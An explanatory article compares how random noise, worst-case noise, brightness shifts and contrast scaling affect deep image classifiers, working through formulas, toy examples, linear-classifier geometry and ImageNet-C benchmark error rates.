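# Noise, brightness and contrast: which image changes most threaten deep classifiers

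## What noise, brightness and contrast changes are, and how robustness to them is measured

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "aircraft" or "vehicle". Most classifiers today are deep neural networks, which learn the task from large collections of labelled pictures. A network that labels clean photographs well may still make mistakes when the sensor adds grain, when the light is stronger or weaker than usual, or when flat lighting makes the light and dark parts of a scene closer in brightness. Robustness is how well the network's labelling withstands such changes. Comparing robustness to noise, brightness and contrast is difficult because researchers use "noise" for two things and "robustness" for three, and they have no agreed scale for equating an amount of noise with an amount of brightness change.

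### Pixels in, label out

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers. Each pixel in a greyscale picture is one number from 0 (black) to 1 (white), while a colour pixel has three, for red, green and blue. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) uses the example of handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels, each of which is a list of 784 numbers. The network passes the list through layers of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps to produce one score per class. A last step, softmax, divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1 and serve as probabilities. The network's answer is the class with the largest probability.

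A classifier's response to an image change counts as a failure only if the most probable class changes. If the probability of "aircraft" drops from 0.95 to 0.40 but every other class stays below 0.40, the prediction is still "aircraft".

### The formulas and their causes

Random noise changes each pixel independently of the others and of the classifier. Gaussian noise, one of several forms, turns a pixel value x into x + σz, where σ sets the strength and z is drawn separately for each pixel from the standard normal distribution. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) associates it with low light, and *ConwayNet* (Cohen and Gilmore, 2026) associates it with the sensor and its amplifier.

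Shot noise arises because photons arrive one by one and at random, so a pixel that collects nine on average may collect seven or eleven. If a fully white pixel collects k photons on average, the count N for a pixel of value x follows a Poisson distribution with mean kx. The noisy value is N/k, with standard deviation √(x/k). As a pixel gets brighter, its noise therefore grows in absolute terms but shrinks relative to its value.

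Impulse noise leaves most pixel values unchanged and sets the rest, a random share p, to pure black or pure white. Bit errors and dead pixels cause it.

A brightness shift adds the same amount b to every pixel, so a pixel value x becomes x + b. Positive b lightens the image and negative b darkens it. Contrast scaling multiplies each pixel's difference from a fixed grey level μ by the same factor c, so x becomes μ + c(x − μ). Values of c between 0 and 1 reduce the difference between light and dark areas, c = 0 leaves uniform grey, and values above 1 increase the difference. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that in real scenes brightness varies with daylight, and contrast with the lighting and the object's colour.

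If μ is the picture's average m, scaling leaves the average unchanged. For any other μ, the average moves by (1 − c)(μ − m), so part of the "contrast" change is a brightness shift.

Published tests do not all follow these formulas exactly. ImageNet-C, the benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich built from ordinary photographs, only raises brightness and only lowers contrast, to judge by the adapted copy of its code in the software library YAMLE. That code scales contrast about each colour channel's own average. For brightness, it adds b to the largest of the red, green and blue values and scales the other two in proportion. The result equals x + b for a grey pixel, but with b = 0.3 a reddish pixel of (0.4, 0.2, 0.2) becomes (0.7, 0.35, 0.35), where plain addition would give (0.7, 0.5, 0.5). *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and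 colleagues, 2024), which applies formal proof to an Airbus prototype, allows shifts and scalings in both directions and keeps μ at 0.2585 for every picture.

### The same changes on four pixels

The example is a row of four grey pixels with values 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. Their average, 0.5, serves as μ below. Some of the formulas push values outside the displayable range of 0 to 1, so software usually clips them, setting negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1. The last two columns measure how far the clipped row is from the original. The largest pixel change (the L-infinity norm) is the size of the change in the pixel that changed most. The root-mean-square change is the square root of the average squared change across all the pixels.

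| Change | Before clipping | After clipping | Largest pixel change | Root-mean-square change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, b = +0.2 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.8, 1.1 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Contrast, c = 0.5 | 0.3, 0.45, 0.55, 0.7 | 0.3, 0.45, 0.55, 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Contrast, c = 1.5 | −0.1, 0.35, 0.65, 1.1 | 0, 0.35, 0.65, 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.2 (one draw) | −0.04, 0.60, 0.54, 1.06 | 0, 0.60, 0.54, 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
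| Shot noise, k = 10 (one draw) | 0.2, 0.3, 0.7, 1.1 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.7, 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Impulse noise (second pixel hit) | 0.1, 1.0, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.1, 1.0, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The Gaussian draw has made the darker of the two middle pixels the lighter one. Neither a brightness shift nor contrast scaling with a positive factor can reverse the order of two pixels, but both can make different pixels identical through clipping. After a shift of +0.2, every pixel that started at 0.8 or above is the same white, and darkening the picture by 0.2 does not restore the differences between them.

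Not every study clips pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. The definitions in Elboher and colleagues do not include clipping, so a pixel of 0.9 brightened by 0.2 enters the network as 1.1, a value that a real image file could not contain.

### Random noise and worst-case noise

Elboher and colleagues use "noise" to mean the set of all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a limit ε, rather than any of the random processes above. The set includes whichever pattern of changes harms the classifier most, so a useful name for it is worst-case noise. Albarghouthi introduces the same kind of set as a change of "brightness", because each pixel gets a little lighter or darker, although neighbouring pixels may change in opposite directions. The same experiment could therefore be labelled a test of noise in one paper and a test of brightness in another.

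The four pixels show how much more harmful worst-case noise can be than random noise of the same size. Suppose a toy classifier answers "edge" whenever the two right-hand pixels together exceed the two left-hand pixels by more than 0.4. On the clean row the difference is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0, so the answer is "edge". If a coin toss decides whether each pixel moves up or down by 0.2, only one of the sixteen possible patterns changes the answer. In that pattern both left pixels go up and both right pixels go down, which shrinks the difference to 0.2. The classifier is therefore right fifteen times in sixteen under random noise but fails under worst-case noise. Real pictures have hundreds or thousands of pixels, and a harmful pattern can be far rarer among random draws.

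Sensors produce random noise that doesn't depend on the network, so robustness to random noise is what matters for them. Worst-case noise is the right model for an attacker, or for an engineer who wants a guarantee that covers every case.

### Average accuracy, search and proof

The toy classifier also separates three questions that all go by the name of robustness.

One measure is how often the classifier is right when the changes are random. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness this way, as accuracy averaged over pictures and corruptions, where a corruption is a change that takes no account of the classifier. In the toy example, this accuracy is 15/16, or about 94%. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) adds a variant, which is how often the classifier gives the same answer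 on the changed picture as on the clean one. This variant needs no true labels, which is useful once a system is in service, but a network that gives the same wrong answer on both pictures every time gets a perfect score.

Robustness can also be tested by searching for a failure. Ten random draws would hit the toy example's one bad pattern with a probability of about 48%, while an algorithm guided by the scores would find it at once. A picture that makes the classifier fail is a counterexample to its robustness, but a search that finds no failure is much weaker evidence. *DeepCert* (2021), which presents a method for testing and verifying image classifiers, notes that if a picture keeps its label when changed by a given amount, it may still lose it under a smaller change. This can happen because a network's scores don't have to move in one direction as a picture dims. The network could misclassify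 a picture at a contrast factor of 0.7 and classify it correctly at 0.5.

If no pixel in the toy example moves by more than ε, the difference cannot fall below 1.0 − 4ε, which stays above 0.4 as long as ε is less than 0.15. This proves that no failure exists below that strength, so 0.15 is the robust radius for this row, the largest strength up to which the answer cannot change. For a real network, the proof requires a program called a verifier. Each query to it can end in a proof, a counterexample or neither, usually because time ran out. Some verifiers also fail to decide because they compute with ranges that are wider than the true ones. In Albarghouthi's example, if the output for class 1 must lie between 0.1 and 0.2 and the output for class 2 between 0.3 and 0.4, class 2 always wins. If the computed range for class 2 is instead 0.15 to 0.4, the two ranges overlap and the method cannot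 decide, even though class 2 may still always win. An undecided query is therefore not evidence of fragility. When the exact radius is too hard to compute, a certificate gives a guaranteed lower bound on it.

Unlike a spot test, a proof that a classifier is robust to all changes up to 0.1 also covers all changes up to 0.05, because the larger set contains the smaller. A counterexample in the smaller set likewise disproves robustness for the larger one. Elboher and colleagues use this to skip more than half of their queries.

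For a given set of images and allowed changes, the share of images proved robust is a lower bound on the share that is truly robust, and the share that survives a search for damaging changes is an upper bound. Average accuracy can be far higher than both. A deployer would therefore learn almost nothing about whether noise or brightness is the greater threat by comparing a proved figure for noise with an average figure for brightness.

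### Matching the strengths

One can't say that noise does more harm than a brightness change without saying how much of each. Researchers have three main ways to match the amounts, and these give different results.

The largest pixel change is a convenient measure for verifiers because bounding it puts a simple limit on each pixel separately. Before clipping, a brightness shift of b has a largest change of b. For contrast scaling, the largest change is |c − 1| times the distance from μ to the pixel value farthest from it, so it depends on the image. Gaussian noise has no fixed largest change. In a 784-pixel image, there is about an 88% chance that at least one pixel changes by more than 3σ.

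Root-mean-square change suits random noise better. For Gaussian noise it is close to σ before clipping, for a brightness shift it is again b, and for contrast scaling about the picture's own average it is |c − 1| times the standard deviation of the pixels. But when a brightness shift and Gaussian noise both have a root-mean-square change of 0.1, some noisy pixels will probably move by more than 0.3, while no brightened pixel moves by more than 0.1. A single white dot on a black background is the extreme case. Albarghouthi puts one on a handwritten 7 to show how badly the largest change can mislead. The dot has a largest change of 1, and a limit of 1 also allows pictures that are entirely black or entirely white. The dot's root-mean-square change over the picture's 784 pixels is only 0.036.

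Neither number tracks what a person sees. Shen and colleagues point out that the same upward shift makes objects harder to see in a bright picture and easier to see in a dark one. They therefore match strengths by visibility, using Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), a formula that estimates how much of the original's visual information survives. Their scale is 1 − VIF, with negative values set to 0, and runs from 0 for an untouched picture to 1 for one in which nothing is left to recognise. It is still a computed approximation of human sight, and it works only for changes to pixel values, not for rotations or other geometric changes.

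Benchmarks often skip the matching and number their settings instead. ImageNet-C has five levels of severity for each corruption, and the YAMLE code gives these constants for severity 3:

| Corruption | Pictures over 64 pixels wide | Pictures up to 32 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, σ | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Shot noise, k | 12 | 100 |
| Impulse noise, share of values hit | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Brightness, b | +0.3 | +0.15 |
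| Contrast, c | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Severity levels are not matched across the rows. At severity 3, the root-mean-square change to a mid-grey pixel of a large picture, before clipping, is 0.18 for Gaussian noise, 0.20 for shot noise, 0.15 for impulse noise and 0.30 for brightness. Brightness is the strongest of the four by this measure, so if a network does worse on the noise, the size of the change is not the reason. Two kinds of noise can also affect accuracy differently at the same severity. *SwordBench* (2026) includes a test of CLIP, a model trained on pictures paired with captions, in which Gaussian noise visibly lowers accuracy from severity 3 but shot noise only from severity 4.

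Because their corruptions differ in difficulty, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide each network's errors on a corruption by those of AlexNet, an older network, on the same corruption. The resulting scores allow comparisons between networks but not between corruptions, since AlexNet scores 100 on every corruption by definition.

To check how much of their visibility scale ImageNet-C covers, Shen and colleagues cut the scale into 40 equal steps and counted a step as covered if at least 20 pictures fell into it. The benchmark's brightness pictures cover 59.0% of the scale and its Gaussian noise pictures 43.6%, with almost none of the noisy ones below 0.5. A network's average score on that noise therefore mostly reflects how it handles heavy noise, and is weak evidence of how it handles the faint grain of a decent camera in daylight.

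## What follows from mathematics before any experiment

Worst-case noise of size ε can be any change that moves no pixel by more than ε, including a brightness shift of ε. If a classifier keeps its answer under all such changes, it also keeps it under the brightness shift. Its robust radius for brightness is therefore at least as large as its robust radius for worst-case noise, whatever its architecture and training.

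Clipping does not affect this, because it only brings a pixel closer to its original value. The colour version of brightness in ImageNet-C does not affect it either, because it never raises a value by more than b. The argument fails if a study applies different rules to the two families. For example, if noisy pictures have to stay between 0 and 1 but brightened ones don't, a picture with a pixel brightened past 1 lies outside the noise set.

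Worst-case noise also covers contrast scaling, provided the noise bound is at least as large as the biggest pixel change the scaling can cause. That change is at most |c − 1| × max(μ, 1 − μ), because max(μ, 1 − μ) is the farthest that a pixel between 0 and 1 can be from μ. For μ = 0.5, a 10% change of contrast moves no pixel by more than 0.05. For the Airbus classifier, where μ is 0.2585, white is the farthest value from μ, and the limit for the same 10% change is 0.074. A proof that this classifier withstands worst-case noise of 0.01 would also cover every contrast factor from 0.987 to 1.013.

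If a harmful brightness change exists, so does a harmful noise pattern, but the reverse does not follow. Elboher and colleagues found the Airbus classifier more vulnerable to noise than to brightness, and only the size of that gap could have come out differently.

Containment also does not rank brightness against contrast or against random noise. Neither the brightness set nor the contrast set contains the other, because contrast scaling moves light and dark pixels in opposite directions, which a brightness shift never does.

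### A linear classifier with 1,024 weights

One can work out all of these gaps by hand for a linear classifier. Such a classifier multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight, adds up the products and a constant, and answers "yes" if the total, its score, is positive. Suppose each picture has 32 × 32 grey pixels, 544 of the weights are +1, the other 480 are −1, and one picture has a score of 10. The answer for that picture changes once its score falls by 10.

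| Change | Effect on the score | Strength that matters |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case noise of size ε | falls by up to 1,024ε | 10/1,024 = 0.0098 |
| Darkening by b | falls by 64b | 10/64 = 0.156 |
| Gaussian noise of strength σ | varies with standard deviation 32σ | 1% failures at σ = 0.134 |

On the usual scale of 0 to 255, these strengths are about 2.5, 40 and 34 grey levels. The strengths for random noise and brightness are similar, and the strength for worst-case noise is far lower.

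The difference comes from cancellation. The worst pattern lowers each pixel that has a positive weight and raises each pixel that has a negative one, so all 1,024 contributions lower the score. If every pixel gets darker, 480 contributions cancel 480 others, leaving 64. With random noise, the contributions have random signs, and a sum of 1,024 such terms is typically about √1,024 = 32 times the size of one. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, prove the general formula for the worst case, in which the change per pixel needed to flip the decision is the score divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values.

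The ranking of noise and brightness depends on the 1% failure rate, which is a convention. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.156 causes errors 2.3% of the time. If both changes have a root-mean-square size of 0.2, the noise causes errors 5.9% of the time, darkening always does and brightening never does. Random noise starts to cause occasional errors at smaller sizes, while a brightness shift causes none until it reaches the decision boundary, after which it always does.

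The effect of a brightness shift also depends on the 544 to 480 split in the signs of the weights. If there were 512 weights of each sign, no brightness shift could change the answer. If all 1,024 weights were positive, darkening would be the worst pattern, and both radii would be 0.0098.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, construct a task in which this second extreme occurs. Pictures in one class contain a vertical line and are lighter by a small amount a at every pixel, while pictures in the other contain a horizontal line and are darker by a. A linear classifier with equal weights ignores the lines and uses only the average brightness. It gets every picture right, but a brightness shift of a is enough to change its answer. If the pictures have 1,024 pixels and a is 0.01, Gaussian noise needs a σ of about 0.138 to cause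 1% of failures, so this classifier is nearly fourteen times more sensitive to brightness than to random noise. Fawzi and colleagues also show that no other linear classifier with perfect accuracy on the task tolerates larger worst-case changes. To do better, a classifier must be flexible enough to recognise the direction of the line.

### Contrast pulls the score towards that of plain grey

A picture with its contrast scaled by c is a mixture of c parts of the original and 1 − c parts of a plain grey picture of level μ. The score of a linear classifier mixes in the same proportions:

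score after scaling = c × (score of the picture) + (1 − c) × (score of plain grey)

As c falls from 1 to 0, the score moves in a straight line from the picture's own score to that of plain grey. Robustness to low contrast therefore depends partly on the score of plain grey, which the constant in the classifier helps to set. Assume again that the picture scores 10 and that μ is 0.5. If plain grey scores −10, the answer changes once c drops below 0.5. If plain grey scores +5, no loss or gain of contrast changes the answer. If it scores +30, a loss of contrast makes the classifier more confident, and the answer changes only when c rises above 1.5.

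Deep networks often score some classes higher than others on a completely black picture. In *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias*, Geng, Ye and colleagues (2022) tested several well-known networks and found this in all of them, most strongly in a vision transformer. The differences come from the constants, or bias terms, that each layer adds to its sums. Without them, a black picture gets the same score for every class.

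Removing the constants also makes the network's answer independent of contrast, as long as the scaling is towards black. Multiplying a picture by c multiplies the output of a convolution by c if the layer adds no constant. The same is true of pooling layers, which take averages or maxima, and of the common ReLU step, which replaces negative numbers with 0. All the class scores end up multiplied by c, and the largest stays the largest. Geng and colleagues tested this with two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used network, on ImageNet photographs:

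| Contrast factor | Accuracy with constants | Accuracy without constants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.37% | 73.82% |
| 0.25 | 66.72% | 73.82% |
| 0.1 | 47.27% | 73.82% |
| 0.05 | 21.81% | 73.82% |
| 0.025 | 3.39% | 73.82% |

Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by 1.55 percentage points. The network also could not use batch normalisation, a standard layer that subtracts stored averages and so breaks the proportionality. The guarantee covers only scaling towards the value that the network receives as zero, not brightness shifts. It also assumes unrounded numbers. With rounding, the smallest factor in the experiment, 0.0001, would turn any ordinary image file completely black.

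### Brightness and contrast can be undone, noise cannot

A simpler way to make a classifier insensitive to both brightness and contrast is to subtract the picture's average from every pixel and divide by the standard deviation of its pixels. A brightness shift or contrast scaling turns each pixel x into ax + b, with the same a and b everywhere. The average becomes a times the old average plus b, and the standard deviation becomes a times the old one. Subtracting the new average therefore removes b, and dividing by the new standard deviation removes a.

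The row of four pixels from the earlier example, 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, becomes −1.37, −0.34, 0.34 and 1.37. The row with half the contrast gives exactly the same numbers. The row brightened by 0.2 and clipped gives −1.45, −0.29, 0.48 and 1.26, which is close but not equal. The row with Gaussian noise gives −1.50, 0.18, 0.01 and 1.31, and its two middle pixels are still in the wrong order.

Saied and Fleuret (2026), in *Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising*, prove that this works with any network. Their networks remove noise from pictures, so they must restore the original average and contrast at the end. A classifier can skip that step because a label has no brightness or contrast to restore. Saied and Fleuret compute one average and one standard deviation over all pixels and colour channels. Separate statistics for each channel would also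 erase overall colour casts, which may or may not be desirable. A completely uniform picture has a standard deviation of 0 and needs a special rule. In practice they add 0.00001 to the standard deviation, so the invariance is only approximate for pictures that are almost uniform.

Clipping and rounding limit what normalisation can recover. An ordinary image file has 256 levels per colour, and a contrast factor of 0.05 squeezes them into about 13. Stretching the picture back to full contrast leaves each pixel wrong by up to 10 levels, or 0.039 on a 0-to-1 scale, so the lost precision behaves like weak noise. This noise is probably too weak to explain why networks fail at low contrast. Franceschi and colleagues found that VGG-19, another common network, kept its label on most ImageNet pictures even with 8 levels (3 bits), although they chose the levels to suit each picture and scattered the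 rounding errors. The ordinary ResNet-50 in the contrast experiment fell to 21.81% accuracy without any rounding.

Noise is harder to undo than changes in brightness and contrast. A program can undo those changes with two numbers, which it can calculate from the picture's average and standard deviation. Noise on 1,024 pixels introduces 1,024 independent unknowns, and many combinations of clean picture and noise produce the same noisy picture, so a denoiser can only make an informed guess. Saied and Fleuret trained one for Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of exactly 25 grey levels, and it still left a typical error of about 8 levels on a standard set of twelve test pictures.

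The order of the changes also matters. If a scene loses nine tenths of its contrast before the sensor adds noise of 0.02, restoring the contrast multiplies the noise by ten, to 0.2. Noise can therefore still be a problem in a dim photograph after software has corrected its brightness.

Normalisation gives almost no protection against noise. In the example with 1,024 weights, subtracting the average has the same effect as reducing every weight by 0.0625, which makes the weights sum to zero, so no brightness shift can change the answer. But brightness is only one direction out of 1,024, and noise can still change the score along the other 1,023. The absolute values of the weights still add up to 1,020, so with a score of 10 the worst-case radius stays at 0.0098, and the σ at which 1% of answers fail rises only from 0.134 to 0.135.

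Normalisation also has a drawback when brightness carries information. In the task with vertical and horizontal lines, a linear classifier can tell the classes apart only by their brightness, which normalisation would remove.

### The gap grows with the number of pixels

To change a linear classifier's decision, random noise must typically be longer than the worst-case noise pattern by a factor that grows with the square root of d, the number of pixel values. Length here is Euclidean, which equals the root-mean-square change multiplied by √d. Only about 1/√d of a random pattern's length changes the classifier's score, because the pattern points almost entirely in directions that don't affect it. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard first proved this in a 2015 paper.

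Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give a formula that links the error rate under random noise to the smallest change that causes an error. If a linear classifier fails with probability p under Gaussian noise of strength σ, the nearest error lies −σΦ⁻¹(p) away from the original image, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With a 1% failure rate at σ = 0.1, that distance is 0.23 regardless of the number of pixels. But the length of a typical noise pattern grows with the number of dimensions, from 0.17 in three dimensions to 5.54 in 3,072, the dimension of a 32 × 32 colour image. For an image of that size, the nearest error is more than twenty times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy is.

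*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extends the result to classifiers whose decision boundary, the surface in the space of all pictures where the answer changes, is slightly curved. If an attacker may use only m randomly chosen directions out of d, the smallest harmful change is about √(d/m) times the unrestricted minimum. With 1% of the directions, the attacker needs a change only ten times as large. In tests on four combinations of networks and datasets, the measured ratio was on average between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted one. These tests used at least 1% of the directions, or about 1,500 for the large photographs, so they do not directly check the case of a single random direction.

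A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so √d is about 388. For a random direction in this space, the theorem predicts a radius hundreds of times larger than the worst-case radius in Euclidean length. Brightness is a single direction, but not a random one. Photographs in a training set differ in brightness, and a network may learn to ignore these differences or to use them as a clue. Some researchers also explain sensitivity by how coarse or fine a pattern is, and a brightness shift is the coarsest possible. The √d rule is best treated as the result to expect from a network that has learned nothing in particular about brightness.

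The gap also depends on how one measures the size of a change. Franceschi and colleagues show that if size means the largest pixel change and each pixel's noise is drawn evenly from a fixed range, the gap for typical weights is still proportional to √d. But it disappears for a classifier that reads only one pixel, because there is no noise from other pixels to cancel out.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, express the same geometry as a probability. If the boundary near a picture is flat, the chance that random noise of a given length crosses it falls exponentially as the dimension grows. This makes random testing a very poor way to find worst-case failures. On ImageNet, small targeted changes fooled ResNet-50 on 94.2% of pictures. Trying 2,000 random changes up to ten times as large on each of those pictures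 changed the label at least once for only 2.5% of them. However, random noise continues to cause failures at a steady rate if typical pictures get closer to the boundary as the dimension grows.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows a similar split in regression, for linear models that predict a number from many normally distributed inputs. As the number of inputs grows, the loss from the very worst change does not vanish, but if one may ignore a fixed share of the possible changes, however small, the loss from the rest does.

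### Where deep networks depart from the linear picture

The containment argument holds for every network, but the numbers from linear classifiers are only approximations for deep ones. In *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) derive the exact failure rate of a linear classifier with any number of classes under Gaussian noise. For a deep network, they replace the boundaries with flat ones that match the network's slope at the picture. They prove that, for gently curved boundaries, the error from this approximation stays within a limit that rises with the noise strength and the curvature. The linear estimate is therefore most trustworthy for faint noise.

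Han and colleagues also show that, with many pixels, the Gaussian formula works for other noise that varies independently from pixel to pixel, because a sum of many small independent terms is close to normal. Impulse noise needs a correction because it also reduces average contrast. If black and white are equally likely, a pixel with original value x has an average noisy value of 0.5 + (1 − p)(x − 0.5), where p is the share of pixels turned black or white. This scales contrast around mid-grey by 1 − p. At ImageNet-C's severity 3 for large pictures, p is 0.09, so impulse noise includes a 9% loss of contrast.

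When Ford and colleagues compared their formula with real networks, most images were close to the prediction. The largest deviation was in a network trained on worst-case noise, whose nearest errors were farther away than the formula predicted from its failures under random noise. The relationship did not hold at all for a handwritten-digit network with the same kind of training, which tolerated small worst-case changes better but random noise no better.

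Sutton and colleagues' experiments on small pictures deviate in the other direction. They trained networks to tell apart two classes of 32 × 32 colour photographs and again tried 2,000 random changes on each picture, up to ten times as long as the change the attack found. If the boundary were flat and at the distance the attack found, a single random change of the maximum length would succeed about 1.5 times in 100 million, and about 3 pictures in 100,000 would change label at least once in 2,000 tries. In the median test, 41% of pictures did. The boundaries may bend towards the pictures. The attack may also have missed the shortest route, and overestimating the distance by a factor of about 1.6 would account for the result.

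Noise that depends on the picture can violate the assumption that its direction is random. Franceschi and colleagues added Gaussian noise only to nearly white pixels in 30,000 ImageNet photographs. The amount of noise VGG-19 tolerated mostly stayed within the predicted range, but it sometimes exceeded the theory's upper limit on pictures with large white areas. They suggest that white pixels often belong to the background, so the noise falls on parts of the picture that matter less to the network's decision.

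These results don't establish how a network behaves along a long, fixed path such as a brightness shift of 0.3, where its scores may rise and fall several times. But that path can be searched completely. In an ordinary greyscale file, shifting the brightness by whole grey levels produces at most 510 altered versions of a picture, so we can find out without a verifier whether any of them changes the classification by running the classifier on them all. Noise produces too many versions to check this way. If each of 1,024 pixels can stay the same or move one level up or down, there are already 3 to the power of 1,024 versions.

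## Benchmarks on everyday photographs

Researchers have altered photographs and counted trained networks' errors to find out whether random noise or a brightness shift does more harm, because mathematics doesn't settle the question. In *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, Dodge and Karam (2016) made an early comparison using four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They applied increasing amounts of Gaussian noise, blur, contrast loss and two kinds of file compression to 10,000 test pictures, ten from each category.

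Noise and blur did the most harm. Noise with a standard deviation of 90 grey levels (σ = 0.35 on the 0-to-1 scale) brought average accuracy below 20%, although Dodge and Karam thought people could still recognise the pictures easily. Lower contrast did little harm, and JPEG compression did little until the quality setting fell below 10 out of 100. Dodge and Karam did not test brightness.

Their contrast result can't hold over the whole range they tested. They lowered contrast by blending each picture with a grey one in steps of a tenth, and the last step leaves only grey, which no network can classify. The noise and contrast changes also differ in size. Blending a picture with its own average grey produces a root-mean-square change no larger than the standard deviation of its pixels. If that standard deviation is 0.25, halving the contrast is a change of 0.125, while the noise in the experiment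 went up to 0.39.

Dodge and Karam also examined the layer outputs of VGG-16, the most robust of the four networks, on one photograph of a cat. Noise activated many filters in the first layer, and the disturbance carried through to the last convolutional layer. Blur barely changed the first layer's output but changed the later output a lot. One photograph is weak evidence, but the noise result makes sense, because early filters often compute differences between neighbouring pixels. A brightness shift cancels out of such a difference, and halving the contrast halves it. Independent noise on each pixel adds a random amount to the difference, so the filter may respond as if to an edge where there is none.

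### A ratio that hides the difficulty

Hendrycks and Dietterich made this kind of test standard with ImageNet-C. They applied 15 corruptions at five severities to ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, which gives 3.75 million altered pictures. The corruptions come in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
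- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train networks on these corruptions, because they want to measure how networks handle changes they haven't met before. The score for one corruption is the corruption error:

corruption error = (the network's error rates, summed over the five severities) ÷ (AlexNet's error rates, summed over the same five)

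ResNet-50 has a corruption error of 80% for Gaussian noise, 71% for contrast and 57% for brightness. Corruption error is a model's error rate divided by AlexNet's on the same corruption. AlexNet gets 88.6% of the pictures with Gaussian noise wrong on average, 85.3% of the low-contrast ones and 56.5% of the brightened ones, so dividing by its error rates removes much of the difference between the corruptions. ResNet-50 makes about 2.2 times as many errors with Gaussian noise as with brightness, but its corruption error is only 1.4 times as high.

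Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that any baseline could be used, even one that gets every picture wrong. With that baseline, the score would have been the network's average error, with no adjustment for the unequal difficulty.

Multiplying the published ratios by AlexNet's average errors, which are listed in an appendix, recovers the error rates. These may be off by up to half a percentage point because the ratios are rounded to whole percentages.

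| Network | Clean pictures | Gaussian noise | Contrast | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 88.6% | 85.3% | 56.5% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 78.9% | 68.2% | 38.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 77.1% | 66.5% | 39.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 32.2% |

Gaussian noise adds 47 percentage points to ResNet-50's error rate, contrast adds 37 and brightness adds 8. The order is the same for all seven networks that Hendrycks and Dietterich list.

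Contrast changes hurt ResNet-50 much more than brightness changes, at least at these settings, so the two shouldn't be grouped together as mild "lighting" changes. Brightness is the easiest of the 15 corruptions by a wide margin, and the next easiest, JPEG compression, has an error rate of 46.7%. Contrast is close to the average for all 15, which is 61%. The three kinds of noise are among the four hardest, with error rates of 76.6% for impulse noise, 73.3% for shot noise and 70.9% for Gaussian noise. Only frosted-glass blur, at 73.5%, does comparable damage.

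Better networks have also gained less on noise than on brightness or contrast. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, error fell by 19.6 points on clean pictures, 24.3 on brightened ones and 24.7 on low-contrast ones, but only 17.7 on pictures with Gaussian noise. ResNet-50 is right more often than AlexNet on noisy pictures because it is a better classifier overall, but noise reduces its accuracy slightly more than it reduces AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich found something similar across the whole benchmark. To separate robustness from general accuracy, they subtract each network's clean error from its error on altered pictures, then divide the result by AlexNet's. On that measure ResNet-50 scores 105% on average, a little worse than AlexNet's 100%.

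They also tried two repairs that bear on the argument that software can undo contrast changes more easily than noise. The first evened out contrast region by region before the picture entered the network. With five further rounds of training on such pictures, ResNet-50's average corruption error fell from 76.7% to 74.5%. The second, a standard denoising program, raised the average to 82.1%. The program estimated the noise in each picture first and was supposed to leave clean ones nearly unchanged. It helped with noisy pictures, but it also smoothed away fine detail in pictures without noise, and the losses there outweighed the gains.

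### A smaller change that does more harm

The noise might do more harm simply because the benchmark applies more of it. The constants in YAMLE's adapted copy of the code can be used to check this. Earlier, brightness was the larger change for a mid-grey pixel at severity 3, before clipping. The table below covers all severities and includes clipping. It assumes a greyscale picture with pixel values spread evenly between 0 and 1. "RMS" is the root-mean-square change.

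| Severity | Gaussian noise, σ | RMS | Brightness, b | RMS | Contrast, c | RMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | +0.1 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.11 | +0.2 | 0.19 | 0.3 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.16 | +0.3 | 0.27 | 0.2 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.22 | +0.4 | 0.34 | 0.1 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.29 | +0.5 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.27 |

Brightening is the larger change at every severity, so the order of the errors is the reverse of the order of the sizes.

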